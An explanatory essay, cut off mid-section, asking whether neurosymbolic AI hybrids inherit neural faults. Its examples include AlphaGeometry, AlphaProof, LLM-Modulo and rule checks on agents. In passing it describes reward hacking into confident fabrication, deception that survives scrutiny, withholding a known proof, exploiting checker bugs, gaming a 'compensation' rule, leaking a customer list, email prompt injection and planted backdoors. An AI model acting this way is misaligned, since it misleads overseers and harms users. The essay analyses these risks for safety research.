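# Whether neurosymbolic AI systems inherit the failures of their neural components

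## What a neurosymbolic hybrid is, and what it could inherit

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using many examples. Phone dictation, for example, can recognise "Tuesday" without a programmer having written a rule for what the word sounds like. In a symbolic program, people write the rules, and the program applies them to discrete symbols such as names, dates or logical formulas. For example, a calendar program might have a rule that prevents two meetings from being booked in the same slot, and anyone with the source code can find that rule.

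A neurosymbolic hybrid combines a neural component, whose behaviour is determined by learned weights, with a symbolic component, which applies explicit rules. When someone tells a phone to "book Anna on Tuesday at three", a network turns the sound into a structured request (person, day, hour), and the calendar's rules determine whether the slot is free. The interface is where one component's output becomes the other's input, in this case the structured request. If the network enters the wrong Anna, the calendar will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong person.

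People use the word "neurosymbolic" loosely, but some authors define it strictly. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system only if it contains an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, and those operations constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or use. A large language model (a network trained to continue text, like the one behind ChatGPT) does not qualify merely by searching the web or writing out its reasoning in English, unless some program executes or checks what it wrote. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) likewise holds that symbolic input and output do not make a language model neurosymbolic. He also separates hybrid systems, in which two components communicate, from integrated ones, which build the logic into the network's architecture or its loss function (the quantity that training minimises).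 The question of inherited faults applies most clearly to hybrids, because they keep a recognisable network, with its faults, as a separate component.

Researchers propose such systems as a safer alternative to ordinary language models. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, prefer logical guarantees to costly alignment after training, and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) presents sound symbolic reasoning as an answer to hallucination. Hybrids might also be a hedge, because a system that works differently may not have a fault that all mainstream models share. But testing has lagged behind the claims, and *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) notes that no full empirical study has examined whether these systems are as trustworthy as their proponents claim.

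### Five arrangements

The two components can meet in many ways. Five arrangements cover most of the systems in dispute.

- A network guides a search. The symbolic component works through possible moves or proof steps, and the network suggests which to try, as in Google DeepMind's geometry program AlphaGeometry.
- A network proposes and a checker accepts or rejects. DeepMind's AlphaProof generates candidate proofs, and the proof assistant Lean, a program for writing and checking formal mathematics, goes through every step.
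- A network translates and a solver answers. The network turns a word problem into equations or logical formulas, and the solver computes what follows from them.
- A network recognises concepts and rules draw the conclusion. An image classifier outputs "red light" or "pedestrian", and a written rule turns either into "stop".
- A network acts and a filter blocks. A software agent proposes a payment, say, and a symbolic filter known as a shield stops any action that could lead to a forbidden state.

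Most of these rely on a specification, a formal statement of what an output or action must satisfy, which somebody has to write. Translating a statement from ordinary language into a formal one is called formalization, or autoformalization when a model does it. A formalization is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original. A checker is sound if it accepts only what follows from its axioms and rules. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each proof step. The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a formal guarantee to hold, including software and assumptions.

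A sound solver does not guarantee an answer that is faithful to the original problem. If the network mistranslates the problem, the solver will return a correct solution to a different one. This is why Mättas and colleagues warn that "well-formed-but-wrong artifacts remain possible" even when a symbolic engine executes and checks what the network produced.

### The failures in question

Fabrication, which most of the literature calls hallucination, means producing plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

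Their explanation is statistical. Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose the training text contains no errors at all. Now use the model as a classifier: count a string as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test this on a mixture that is half valid text and half random errors. If m is the rate at which the classifier goes wrong, then the rate r at which the model generates errors satisfies

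r ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which Kalai and colleagues argue is little after the first phase of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects a name to a date, so m is large wherever the training text is silent. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, one should expect the model at this stage to fabricate on at least a fifth of them. Nothing in the argument depends on the network's architecture, so a hybrid with a language model inside starts out with the same tendency.

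Neural networks can also fail on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Their weights are fitted to the training examples, and performance can collapse on cases unlike them, such as an accent absent from the dictation network's training data. Even a slight difference can matter. In experiments that d'Avila Garcez cites, changing only the naming convention dramatically altered performance on reasoning problems. Hostile inputs are designed to cause a failure, such as an instruction hidden in an email in the hope that an agent will obey it.

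Specification gaming occurs when a system meets the literal objective but defeats its purpose. It is usually called reward hacking when the system learns to do this in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes an ordinary form of it. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models trained on a reward that reflects this preference learn to sound sure whether or not they are right. Some fabrication therefore comes from the reward, and better data would not remove it.

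Learned aims can also differ from the intended ones. Training selects weights by their results on the training cases, and more than one aim may fit those cases equally well. For example, a booking assistant rewarded each time a user accepted a proposed meeting might learn the aim of filling calendars, and the difference would show only with a user who accepts anything.

Finally, deception is giving users or overseers a false picture of something the system itself represents correctly. A deceptive sentence can match a fabricated one word for word, even though different processes produce them.

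That difference matters for remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind document, calls it a mistake when a system causes harm without knowing that it would, and misalignment when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong. ("Know" is used very broadly here and includes learned biases that work like instinct.) A slightly wider definition of misalignment suits hybrids better. Under it, a system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its designers or users did not intend, whether or not this has caused harm yet, but not when it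 makes a mistake in pursuing the intended ones.

Fabrication and failure on unusual inputs are then usually errors, while divergent aims and deception are misalignment. Specification gaming can be either: it is an error if a program finds a loophole once by accident, and misalignment if training has made it search for loopholes reliably.

Shah and colleagues would guard against mistakes with better capabilities, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, shields that verify the safety of actions, and staged deployment. For misalignment, they rely first on oversight and training, then on monitoring and access control like those a company would use against an untrusted insider. A more capable grid controller would burn out fewer lines by accident, but if it had learned to aim at bringing the line down, greater capability would make it better at doing so. Symbolic methods can help against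 both problems, since access control also consists largely of explicit rules. But evidence that a rule catches accidental errors is weak evidence that it will stop a system that tries to get around it.

### When the symbolic component constrains, and when it merely wraps

Let S be the set of outputs that the symbolic component admits, and let F be the set of outputs that show a given failure. If S and F do not overlap, the symbolic component constrains the network with respect to that failure, because the hybrid cannot produce an output in F whatever the weights are. If they do overlap, the symbolic component merely wraps the network, because the network determines which output in S is produced, and nothing on the symbolic side keeps that output out of F.

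Suppose a calendar program has a rule against double booking, and a language model reads email and proposes appointments to it. No double booking can pass the rule, so for that failure S and F are disjoint. This holds whether the model is careless, misled by a deceptive email, or deliberately sabotaging the schedule. The rule doesn't check who a meeting is with, so for bookings with the wrong person, the overlap contains every wrong person at every free hour. If the model proposes 100 bookings, of which ten clash with existing meetings and another five, all in free slots, are with the wrong person, the rule blocks only the ten. The share of bookings with the wrong person then rises from 5 in 100 to 5 in 90. In general, the failing share after filtering is P(S ∩ F)/P(S), where P is the probability that a proposal from the network falls in a given set. This share can rise when the filter mostly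 removes outputs that did not show the failure in question.

Rules that act only during training, as penalties in the loss, do not shrink S. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it, since a penalty permits trade-offs and guarantees nothing about the next input. A bug in the trusted base enlarges S without anyone noticing. The rules also constrain only symbols, whereas people mostly care about failures in the world. If the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, assigning the wrong meanings to symbols while still getting the right answers in training, S and F can overlap in the world even if they are disjoint at the level of symbols.

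The symbolic component also needs the information that separates good outputs from bad ones. A rule that checks whether an answer is a valid date admits all three of the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave. The calendar doesn't record which Anna the user meant, so it can't exclude the wrong one. An airline's database records who owns each ticket, so a rule that uses it can completely exclude one kind of wrong-person error. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-line rule that checks, before any cancellation, that the user owns the ticket.

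Their study also gives a rough idea of how many requirements are tractable. Hong and colleagues went through the written safety and security rules for three narrow agents. Explicit checks could enforce 42 of 51 rules for the customer service agent, 17 of 18 for the in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical records agent, or 74% overall. Nearly all of those checks were simple. The remaining rules concerned tone, fabrication, following a procedure in order, and common-sense judgement. Rules against fabrication are among them because a program has no short test for whether free text follows a rule such as "give no information that the user or the tools did not provide".

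The 74% is uncertain partly because a language model wrote the medical rules, as no benchmark supplied any. Among the 80 agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no safety or security rules, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. Nobody can show that S avoids F until someone writes F down. However, Hong and colleagues regard the 74% as a lower bound, since other symbolic methods might enforce more.

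Better models help, but they don't replace a disjoint S. On the customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%, entirely because the network chose better within the same S. A check that excludes the violation reduces its rate to zero with either model. A check that blocked everything would do the same, so this result means little unless the system still completes its tasks. In these experiments, task completion stayed level or improved, perhaps because a blocked action prompts the agent to try something else.

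Engineers can sometimes rewrite a requirement so that a program can enforce it. One airline rule says that the agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, but deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation". An agent could game this specification by inviting every passenger to type the word, which would satisfy the new rule but defeat the purpose of the old one. The guarantee covers only the formalized F, so the original F may still overlap with S.

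The test is also hard to apply to misalignment, because S and F are sets of outputs and an aim is not an output. A symbolic rule of this kind can exclude acts, but not the divergent aim behind them. It still has an advantage over methods that depend on good behaviour, because it holds whatever the weights are, even if they encode hostile aims. The calendar rejects a double booking whether it is malicious or accidental. For an agent that acts over days, though, the output to consider is the whole sequence of its actions, since each action may be admissible while the sequence falls in F.

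## The case that the symbolic part contains neural errors

Most people who expect symbolic components to contain errors from neural ones are not defending neural networks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on networks alone, holds that networks learn well from examples but reason unreliably, while symbolic programs reason reliably but learn poorly from examples. On this view a trustworthy system needs both, and in 2024 he cited AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof in support. D'Avila Garcez puts more weight on inspection, arguing that if people can extract rules from a trained network, they can reason about those rules, correct them and put them back.

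Byron Cook and Leonardo de Moura come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software mathematically. Cook leads work on automated reasoning at Amazon, where one product translates a company's written policy into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. De Moura, who created Lean, argues that it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote a proof, because the kernel checks every step. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) likewise have AI explore and conjecture while Lean verifies, and they call the reliability of that verification absolute.

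### Checking is easier than finding

The argument relies on the fact that an answer can be easier to check than to find. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 24 attempts, the last of which is 89. Confirming the pair 89 and 97 takes a single multiplication, which is just as reliable if the pair came from a lucky guess.

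Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. A checker goes through a written proof once, but a program looking for a proof has to choose among possible steps. With ten plausible choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step sequences. A neural network can make the search feasible by guessing which steps are worth trying. If the checker catches every bad guess, the network can be wrong most of the time without the system accepting an invalid proof.

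A small model shows how far this goes. Let p be the probability that a proposal from the network is correct, and let ε be the probability that the checker accepts an incorrect one. Assume that the checker accepts all correct proposals. Then the share of accepted proposals that are wrong is

ε(1 − p) / (p + ε(1 − p))

For a sound checker ε is zero, so the share of accepted proposals that are wrong is also zero, however small p is. A network that is right once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts per success, but the checker rejects all its wrong proposals. If ε is instead one in a thousand, about half of the proposals accepted from this network are wrong. With the same checker and a network that is right half the time, only about one in a thousand accepted proposals is wrong. So people can ignore the quality of the network only when the checker is sound, and a second language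 model that grades the first one's work is not a sound checker.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has extended the argument from proofs to plans. He and his colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan reliably or check their own plans, but are good sources of ideas. In their proposed framework, LLM-Modulo, a language model writes a complete candidate plan, which external critics then check. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan reaches the goal. Soft critics assess qualities such as style, and may themselves be language models. When a critic finds a fault, the system describes it in the model's next prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the system reaches a set limit.

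Suppose a language model is planning the delivery of a parcel that is in York, and it proposes loading the parcel onto a truck in Leeds. A hard critic that tracks locations reports that the loading step is impossible, and the next plan may send the truck to York first. The critic needs a description of the domain that covers what loading requires, what driving changes and where everything starts. Kambhampati and colleagues would let a language model help draft that description, but have people check it. Any resulting plan is then correct only by the standards of the hard critics.

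### AlphaGeometry: the network only makes suggestions

The best evidence for the argument comes from mathematics, and much of it from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for secondary-school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a system that proves theorems in plane geometry. It takes problems written in a narrow formal language of points and their relations. About 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, excluding combinatorial ones, can be written in this language.

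A symbolic deduction engine runs first and derives everything it can. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does that one". Another part does algebra, writing equalities between angles, ratios or distances as linear equations and looking for further equalities that follow. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it finds that b = d. The two parts exchange results until neither can add anything, which usually takes seconds and at most a few minutes.

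If the statement to prove is among the results, the program stops. Often it isn't, because many olympiad proofs need a point or line that the problem does not mention, and, as *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, purely symbolic deduction cannot introduce new objects. A language model then proposes one construction, and the engine runs again on the enlarged figure. Suppose we want to show that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, and the engine gets stuck. The model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Now BD = DC, so the three sides of triangle ABD match those of triangle ACD, and the engine can finish. A harder problem from 2015 took three extra points.

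The program explores many such suggestions in parallel, keeping the 512 most promising lines of search for up to 16 rounds. After it finds a proof, it removes subsets of the added points and reruns the engine to see whether the conclusion still follows, which keeps useless suggestions out of the final proof.

The training data came from the engine too. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, had the engine derive consequences, and traced each consequence back to the conditions it needed. If a proof needed a point that wasn't part of its conclusion, that point became an example of a useful construction. This gave 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used such constructions. The small network, with 151 million weights, learned from no human proofs.

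The network in AlphaGeometry cannot write a deduction, so a bad suggestion from it cannot make the system present a false statement as proved. Adding the midpoint of BC, for example, adds no assumption about A, B and C. It only gives the symbolic engine more to work with. If the point is useless, the engine spends time on irrelevant facts and the problem remains unsolved.

Trinh and colleagues asked GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, for full proofs of 30 olympiad problems. It solved none and often made errors in both notation and meaning. They then used it only to suggest constructions and left the deduction to the symbolic engine. This combination solved 15 problems, but the engine alone solved 14, so GPT-4 helped little. However, its mistakes now led to wasted attempts instead of false proofs.

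### How much the network contributes

Trinh and colleagues removed parts of the system to test what the network contributes if the symbolic component guarantees correctness. Two other groups then tried using no network at all.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method, a 1970s algebraic technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software could not express four of the 30. They then ran the method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine on a laptop, with five minutes per problem.

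In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept the loop of deduction and construction but replaced the network. Their first version added points at random. Their second, HAGeo, prioritized points with a special property in a numerical drawing of the figure, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on one of the circles.

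| Solver | Source of new points | Solved, of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | none | 7 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Full deduction engine | none | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with GPT-4 | general language model | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | fixed rules | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with Wu's algebraic method | none | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
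| AlphaGeometry | trained language model | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Faster engine, random points | chance | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | numerical heuristics | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems in the original experiment. The trained network accounts for 11 of them, or 7 when compared with hand-written heuristics. That comparison seems fair in computing power, since the heuristic version ran 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. The average IMO gold medallist would solve 25.9 problems in the test set, and the average silver medallist 22.9.

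The result with random points makes the network look much less important, because points chosen at random matched the performance of a network trained on 100 million theorems. It probably helped that the new engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, against 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, which leaves time for many more guesses. The new engine could also handle a case that the old one excluded, in which two definitions give the same point. Because Duan and colleagues changed both the engine and the source of points, their result does not isolate the network's contribution. It does support the argument about trust, since the engine can build valid proofs using points chosen without any knowledge of geometry.

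Neural networks may still help on harder problems. Duan and colleagues consider the 30 problems fairly easy, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, and *GenesisGeo* (2025) warns that purely symbolic search can become inefficient as the possible constructions multiply. The strongest results come from hybrids. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30, and *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that it solves 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, against 54% for the first version.

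*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, a later hybrid in which a general-purpose language model proposes intermediate claims as well as constructions, over up to 200 steps per attempt. The symbolic engine tries to prove each claim, and the model uses the result to decide what to propose next. InternGeometry solved 44 of 50 IMO problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, and did significantly worse when it could propose only constructions. Most of its remaining failures involved calculations that the symbolic engine cannot express, so a better network would not help much with those problems.

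Duan and colleagues report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong, which would reduce its score to 24. If they are right, the error probably came from the symbolic code or the translation of the problem, because the network does not write the deductions. The engine is special-purpose software, and some of its rules rely on numerical checks of a drawing, for instance to confirm that three points don't lie on one line. The engine, these checks and the translation all belong to the trusted base, so errors in them can reach a proof even when the network's errors are kept out.

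### AlphaProof: the network writes the proof

AlphaProof covers more of mathematics and gives its network more freedom, letting it write the proof steps itself. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that training began with about one million problems in ordinary language, which a version of the company's Gemini model translated into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal statements, roughly 80 per original problem.

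This stage can work even if many translations are unfaithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical claim that the system can learn from proving or disproving. If the translator drops the word "positive" from a statement about positive numbers, the result may be false, but a disproof of it is still valid and Lean can check it. During the main training phase, AlphaProof attempted disproofs about half the time.

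AlphaProof tries to prove a statement by applying Lean tactics, which are commands that reduce a goal to simpler goals. Lean shows what remains to be proved, and the network generates tactics and estimates how promising the current position is. A search procedure uses both to decide which branches to extend. Lean returns an error if a tactic does not apply. So if the network cites a theorem it made up, the step fails because Lean can't find it in its library. A branch succeeds when no goals remain and the kernel has accepted the whole proof.

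The method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In AlphaProof, the verified proofs supply the reward. Unlike human raters, the kernel gives no credit for confidence. (It would give credit for exploiting a bug in the kernel, if the system found one.)

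*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a further stage for the hardest problems. The system generates millions of variants of the problem, trains on them, and returns to the original with adjusted weights. The paper's supplement gives solve rates on past IMO problems for computing budgets per problem that range from two minutes to 500 days on a TPU, Google's chip for running neural networks. Over that 360,000-fold increase, the rate rose from 44.8% to 72.6% in algebra, from 38.6% to 75.7% in number theory, and from 11.2% to 20.3% in combinatorics.

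The extra computing changed how many proofs AlphaProof found, but not the kernel's standard for accepting them. The network's weakness in combinatorics still shows, but as unsolved problems. A language model answering in English might have produced a confident but wrong proof for each of them.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions at 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

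The comparison with students needs qualifying. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems finished one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others. People, not the Gemini translator, also turned the contest problems into formal language, so nobody had to rely on a network's reading of the questions. Google DeepMind had automated the translation for training, where mistakes do little harm, but kept it manual for the contest, where a mistake could have meant proving the wrong theorem.

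AlphaProof's proofs also show that the guarantee depends little on a human reader, since Lean checks short proofs and long, dense ones by the same rules. One short proof concerns an inequality from the 2020 IMO: if a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, then (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1. In a few lines, AlphaProof applies a standard inequality between averages, adds a few hints, and leaves the rest to an automatic tactic for arithmetic. Other proofs in the supplement run to half a page of dense code, with variables named "and" and expressions that most mathematicians would find tedious to work through.

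In the notation of the previous section, S is the set of proofs of a given formal statement that Lean accepts, and F is the set of invalid ones. If Lean is sound, S and F are disjoint, so even a misaligned network could not make its kernel accept a false theorem. Such a network could still withhold a proof it was able to find, and its users might wrongly conclude that the problem was too hard.

### Formal proving in 2026

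AI systems no longer need symbolic checking to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model did this in 2025, working entirely in natural language and earning full credit on five problems each. This weakens the claim, associated with Marcus, that neural networks need a symbolic component to reason well. It does not affect de Moura's point about trust, because people still had to grade the answers. Grading becomes a bottleneck in research, where few people may be qualified to judge a proof and even experts miss errors.

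*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. An agent called Rethlas uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write a proof in natural language, and a second copy of the same model checks it for gaps and sends it back if it finds any. Once the second copy finds no gaps, another agent, Archon, translates the proof into Lean. The informal review is a checker with ε above zero, so it mainly saves effort, while the guarantee comes from Lean.

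With this arrangement, the system settled an open problem in commutative algebra posed by the mathematician D. D. Anderson in 2014. Rethlas used a theorem search engine to find a key technical result by another mathematician. Archon then found and filled non-trivial gaps in both the informal proof and the references it relied on. Lean accepted the finished proof with essentially no human involvement. This is roughly what the containment argument predicts, since the gaps in the informal proof did not carry over into the formal one.

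Such work has become common. According to the survey by Ju and colleagues, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult contest for undergraduates. Gauss, from the company Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It built on a plan that people had prepared for dimension 8 and worked from the original paper for dimension 24. A person would need at least months to read 200,000 lines closely enough to vouch for them, so in practice Lean has to check them.

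### What the argument needs

The guarantee in these cases depends on three conditions. The first is that the formal statement is the right one, because Lean only checks a proof of the statement it is given. Ju and colleagues write that after a proof passes, someone must still check that the main statement and its supporting definitions capture the intended mathematics. This is much less work than checking the proof. AlphaGeometry provides a small example of a mismatch. It proved a more general version of a 2004 IMO problem, but the original requires a point to lie between two others, and the general version doesn't guarantee this.

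The checker also has to be sound, and under the formula above, a nearly sound one may not be enough, because systems like AlphaProof make enormous numbers of attempts. A flaw that one proposal in ten million would trigger hardly matters to a mathematician who submits a few proofs a year, but a long automated search could well run into it. A system trained on the checker's results could then learn to exploit the flaw.

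Finally, for the checker to contain the network's errors, the output has to be only a proof. If a proof is needed just to show that a theorem is true, any valid one will do. Plans and programs have other effects, which the checker may not cover. Two delivery plans may satisfy every hard critic, although one sends the driver through a flooded street that the domain model leaves out. A program may come with a valid proof that it sorts a customer list correctly and also send a copy of the list to a stranger, if the specification requires only that the result be in order. In these cases the output passes the checker, but the network's judgement or aims can still decide what happens.

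## The case that the faults pass through, and the case that it depends on the interface

Sceptics of hybrids have in mind failures like the flooded street and the copied customer list. They can accept that a sound checker rejects every invalid proof, but most of the harm they expect from AI has little to do with invalid proofs. They think the network still makes the decisions that matter, so its faults remain in the hybrid. Other researchers think the outcome depends on how the network and the rules are connected.

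### The pass-through argument

Different sceptics defend different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The network determines what the symbols refer to.
2. The network selects among the outputs that the rules admit.
3. If the system has learned any aims, they lie in the network.
4. The rules respond only to the form of the symbols, not to what they stand for.
5. The faults that matter most are wrong meanings, bad selections and divergent aims, and none of these has to show in the form.

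Therefore, the faults that matter most survive in the hybrid.

Suppose a clinic uses a neural network to read patients' notes and propose prescriptions. A symbolic program then checks each proposal against a table of drugs, maximum doses and dangerous combinations. If the network misreads Celexa, an antidepressant, as Celebrex, a painkiller, the program will check the dose of a drug that nobody meant to prescribe (premise 1). If six drugs pass the checks, the network picks one (premise 2). If training rewarded proposals that doctors accepted without comment, the network may have learned to propose whatever doctors don't question, and that tendency is stored in its weights (premise 3). The program only compares names and numbers with its table, so it will pass a well-formed prescription for the wrong illness (premise 4).

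Premise 1 matters most in security, because an attacker who can change what the network perceives can change which symbols reach the rules. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, cite a June 2026 preprint by Manoj Parmar for the view that neurosymbolic systems are "not inherently safe" (their paraphrase). Parmar models a hybrid as a set of attack surfaces that includes neural perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data. An attacker who edits the clinic's table of maximum doses, for example, doesn't need to fool the network. Parmar's claim is broader than the pass-through argument, because a hybrid could keep the network's faults and add some of its own.

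The same premise comes up in arguments about whether people can inspect these systems. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, the questioner hoped that HOUDINI would help with safety. HOUDINI searches for ways to combine small trained networks into a program that people can read. One commenter answered that "we don't know of any neurosymbolic architecture that's meaningfully safer than DL" (deep learning), and credited the argument to a user called tailcalled, who had linked to an essay claiming that deep learning is no less interpretable than logic. A readable program shows how its functions fit together, but not what each one has learned to detect. But the comment has no experiment behind it, and the questioner noted that the essay's critics had asked for concrete examples.

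Some of the best support for premise 2 comes from advocates of hybrids. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* describes AlphaProof's choice of which lemma (intermediate result) to propose as "implicit and opaque", even though Lean guarantees the finished proof. Users can give the system a new lemma, but it cannot explain why it proposes its own. The paper makes a similar point about language models that call tools such as calculators or databases. Even when the tools themselves work correctly, these models' reliability depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and an early mistake can carry over into later steps.

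Premise 3 is nearly true by definition when people wrote the rules, since learned aims can only be in the parts of the system that learned. A planner also has a goal, but a person wrote it and others can read it. The premise is weaker when the system also learns its rules. *The RAIL Principles* discusses AnyBURL, which learns explicit rules from a database of facts and uses those rules to infer new facts. If such a system picks up a bias from its data, the bias may appear in a rule that a person can find and delete.

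Sceptics of formal verification rely mainly on premise 4. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that verification derives guarantees from fully specified rules and symbols, whereas "the real world is a messy place". Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson argues, a prover would still need sufficiently accurate models and data about the starting conditions. In the clinic, no table records what every drug does in every body, so the program can check a prescription only against what its table contains.

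Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but calls this "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". One reason he gives is that developers who built only verified tools would lose out commercially to those building generally capable AI.

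Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds argue against plans to prove AI systems safe, not against neurosymbolic AI as such. Their objection applies to a hybrid system to the extent that the system's guarantee is about the physical world. It has little force against a Lean proof about prime numbers, because that proof doesn't depend on any measurement.

### The interface argument

Marra and colleagues, in a paper from a 2026 workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, see many uses for hybrids, but they write that a symbolic layer that checks outputs gives guarantees "relative to a formal specification". These guarantees extend to what the user wanted only if the specification captures the user's requirement and the symbols have "compatible meanings" in the network and the specification.

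They illustrate the second condition with a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events. The probability that both occur is the product, 0.14. A rule that keeps the network's output between 0 and 1 allows this answer, but it also allows 0.9, which the network would give if it had learned to add the numbers instead of treating them as probabilities.

This repeats premise 4, but Marra and colleagues treat the mismatch as a design problem. For instance, engineers can train the network on concepts that people have labelled, or let users correct its intermediate symbols. Both methods require someone to choose the concepts and supply the labels or corrections.

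They add that a shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. A shield that keeps a robot two metres from people protects only the people the robot's cameras detect. Where full certification isn't feasible, they suggest weaker guarantees, such as a bound on the probability of failure or one that holds only under stated operating conditions.

Agiollo and Omicini (2023), in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, want to judge hybrids by how their parts interact. They adapt each of the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI to hybrids. Robustness, for example, becomes a requirement to assess how the interaction between the symbolic and neural components affects the system's stability. The rules may make the network more stable, or the network may supply the rules with unreliable knowledge. Robustness, safety and bias problems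 can therefore come "from both sides", and testing each component separately could miss a problem that arises only when they are combined.

One of their remarks poses a difficulty for the view that inheriting faults depends on the interface. They write that people can verify whether the symbolic component is biased but cannot define "a-priori" how its interaction with the network will affect the whole system. If that were true of every kind of fault, an engineer could find out whether an interface was safe only after using it.

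### What happens to a planted fault

In an experiment that bears on both arguments, Corallo and colleagues planted a known fault, a backdoor, in a network and measured how often it got past the rules. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then gives an output that an attacker has chosen.

In one of their four tasks, the system had to multiply a handwritten digit, given as an image, by a second digit given as plain data. The hybrid used DeepProbLog, a framework that passes a network's outputs to a probabilistic logic program. The network estimated which digit the image showed, and the program did the multiplication. In the purely neural version, a learned final layer replaced the program, while the rest of the network and the training stayed the same.

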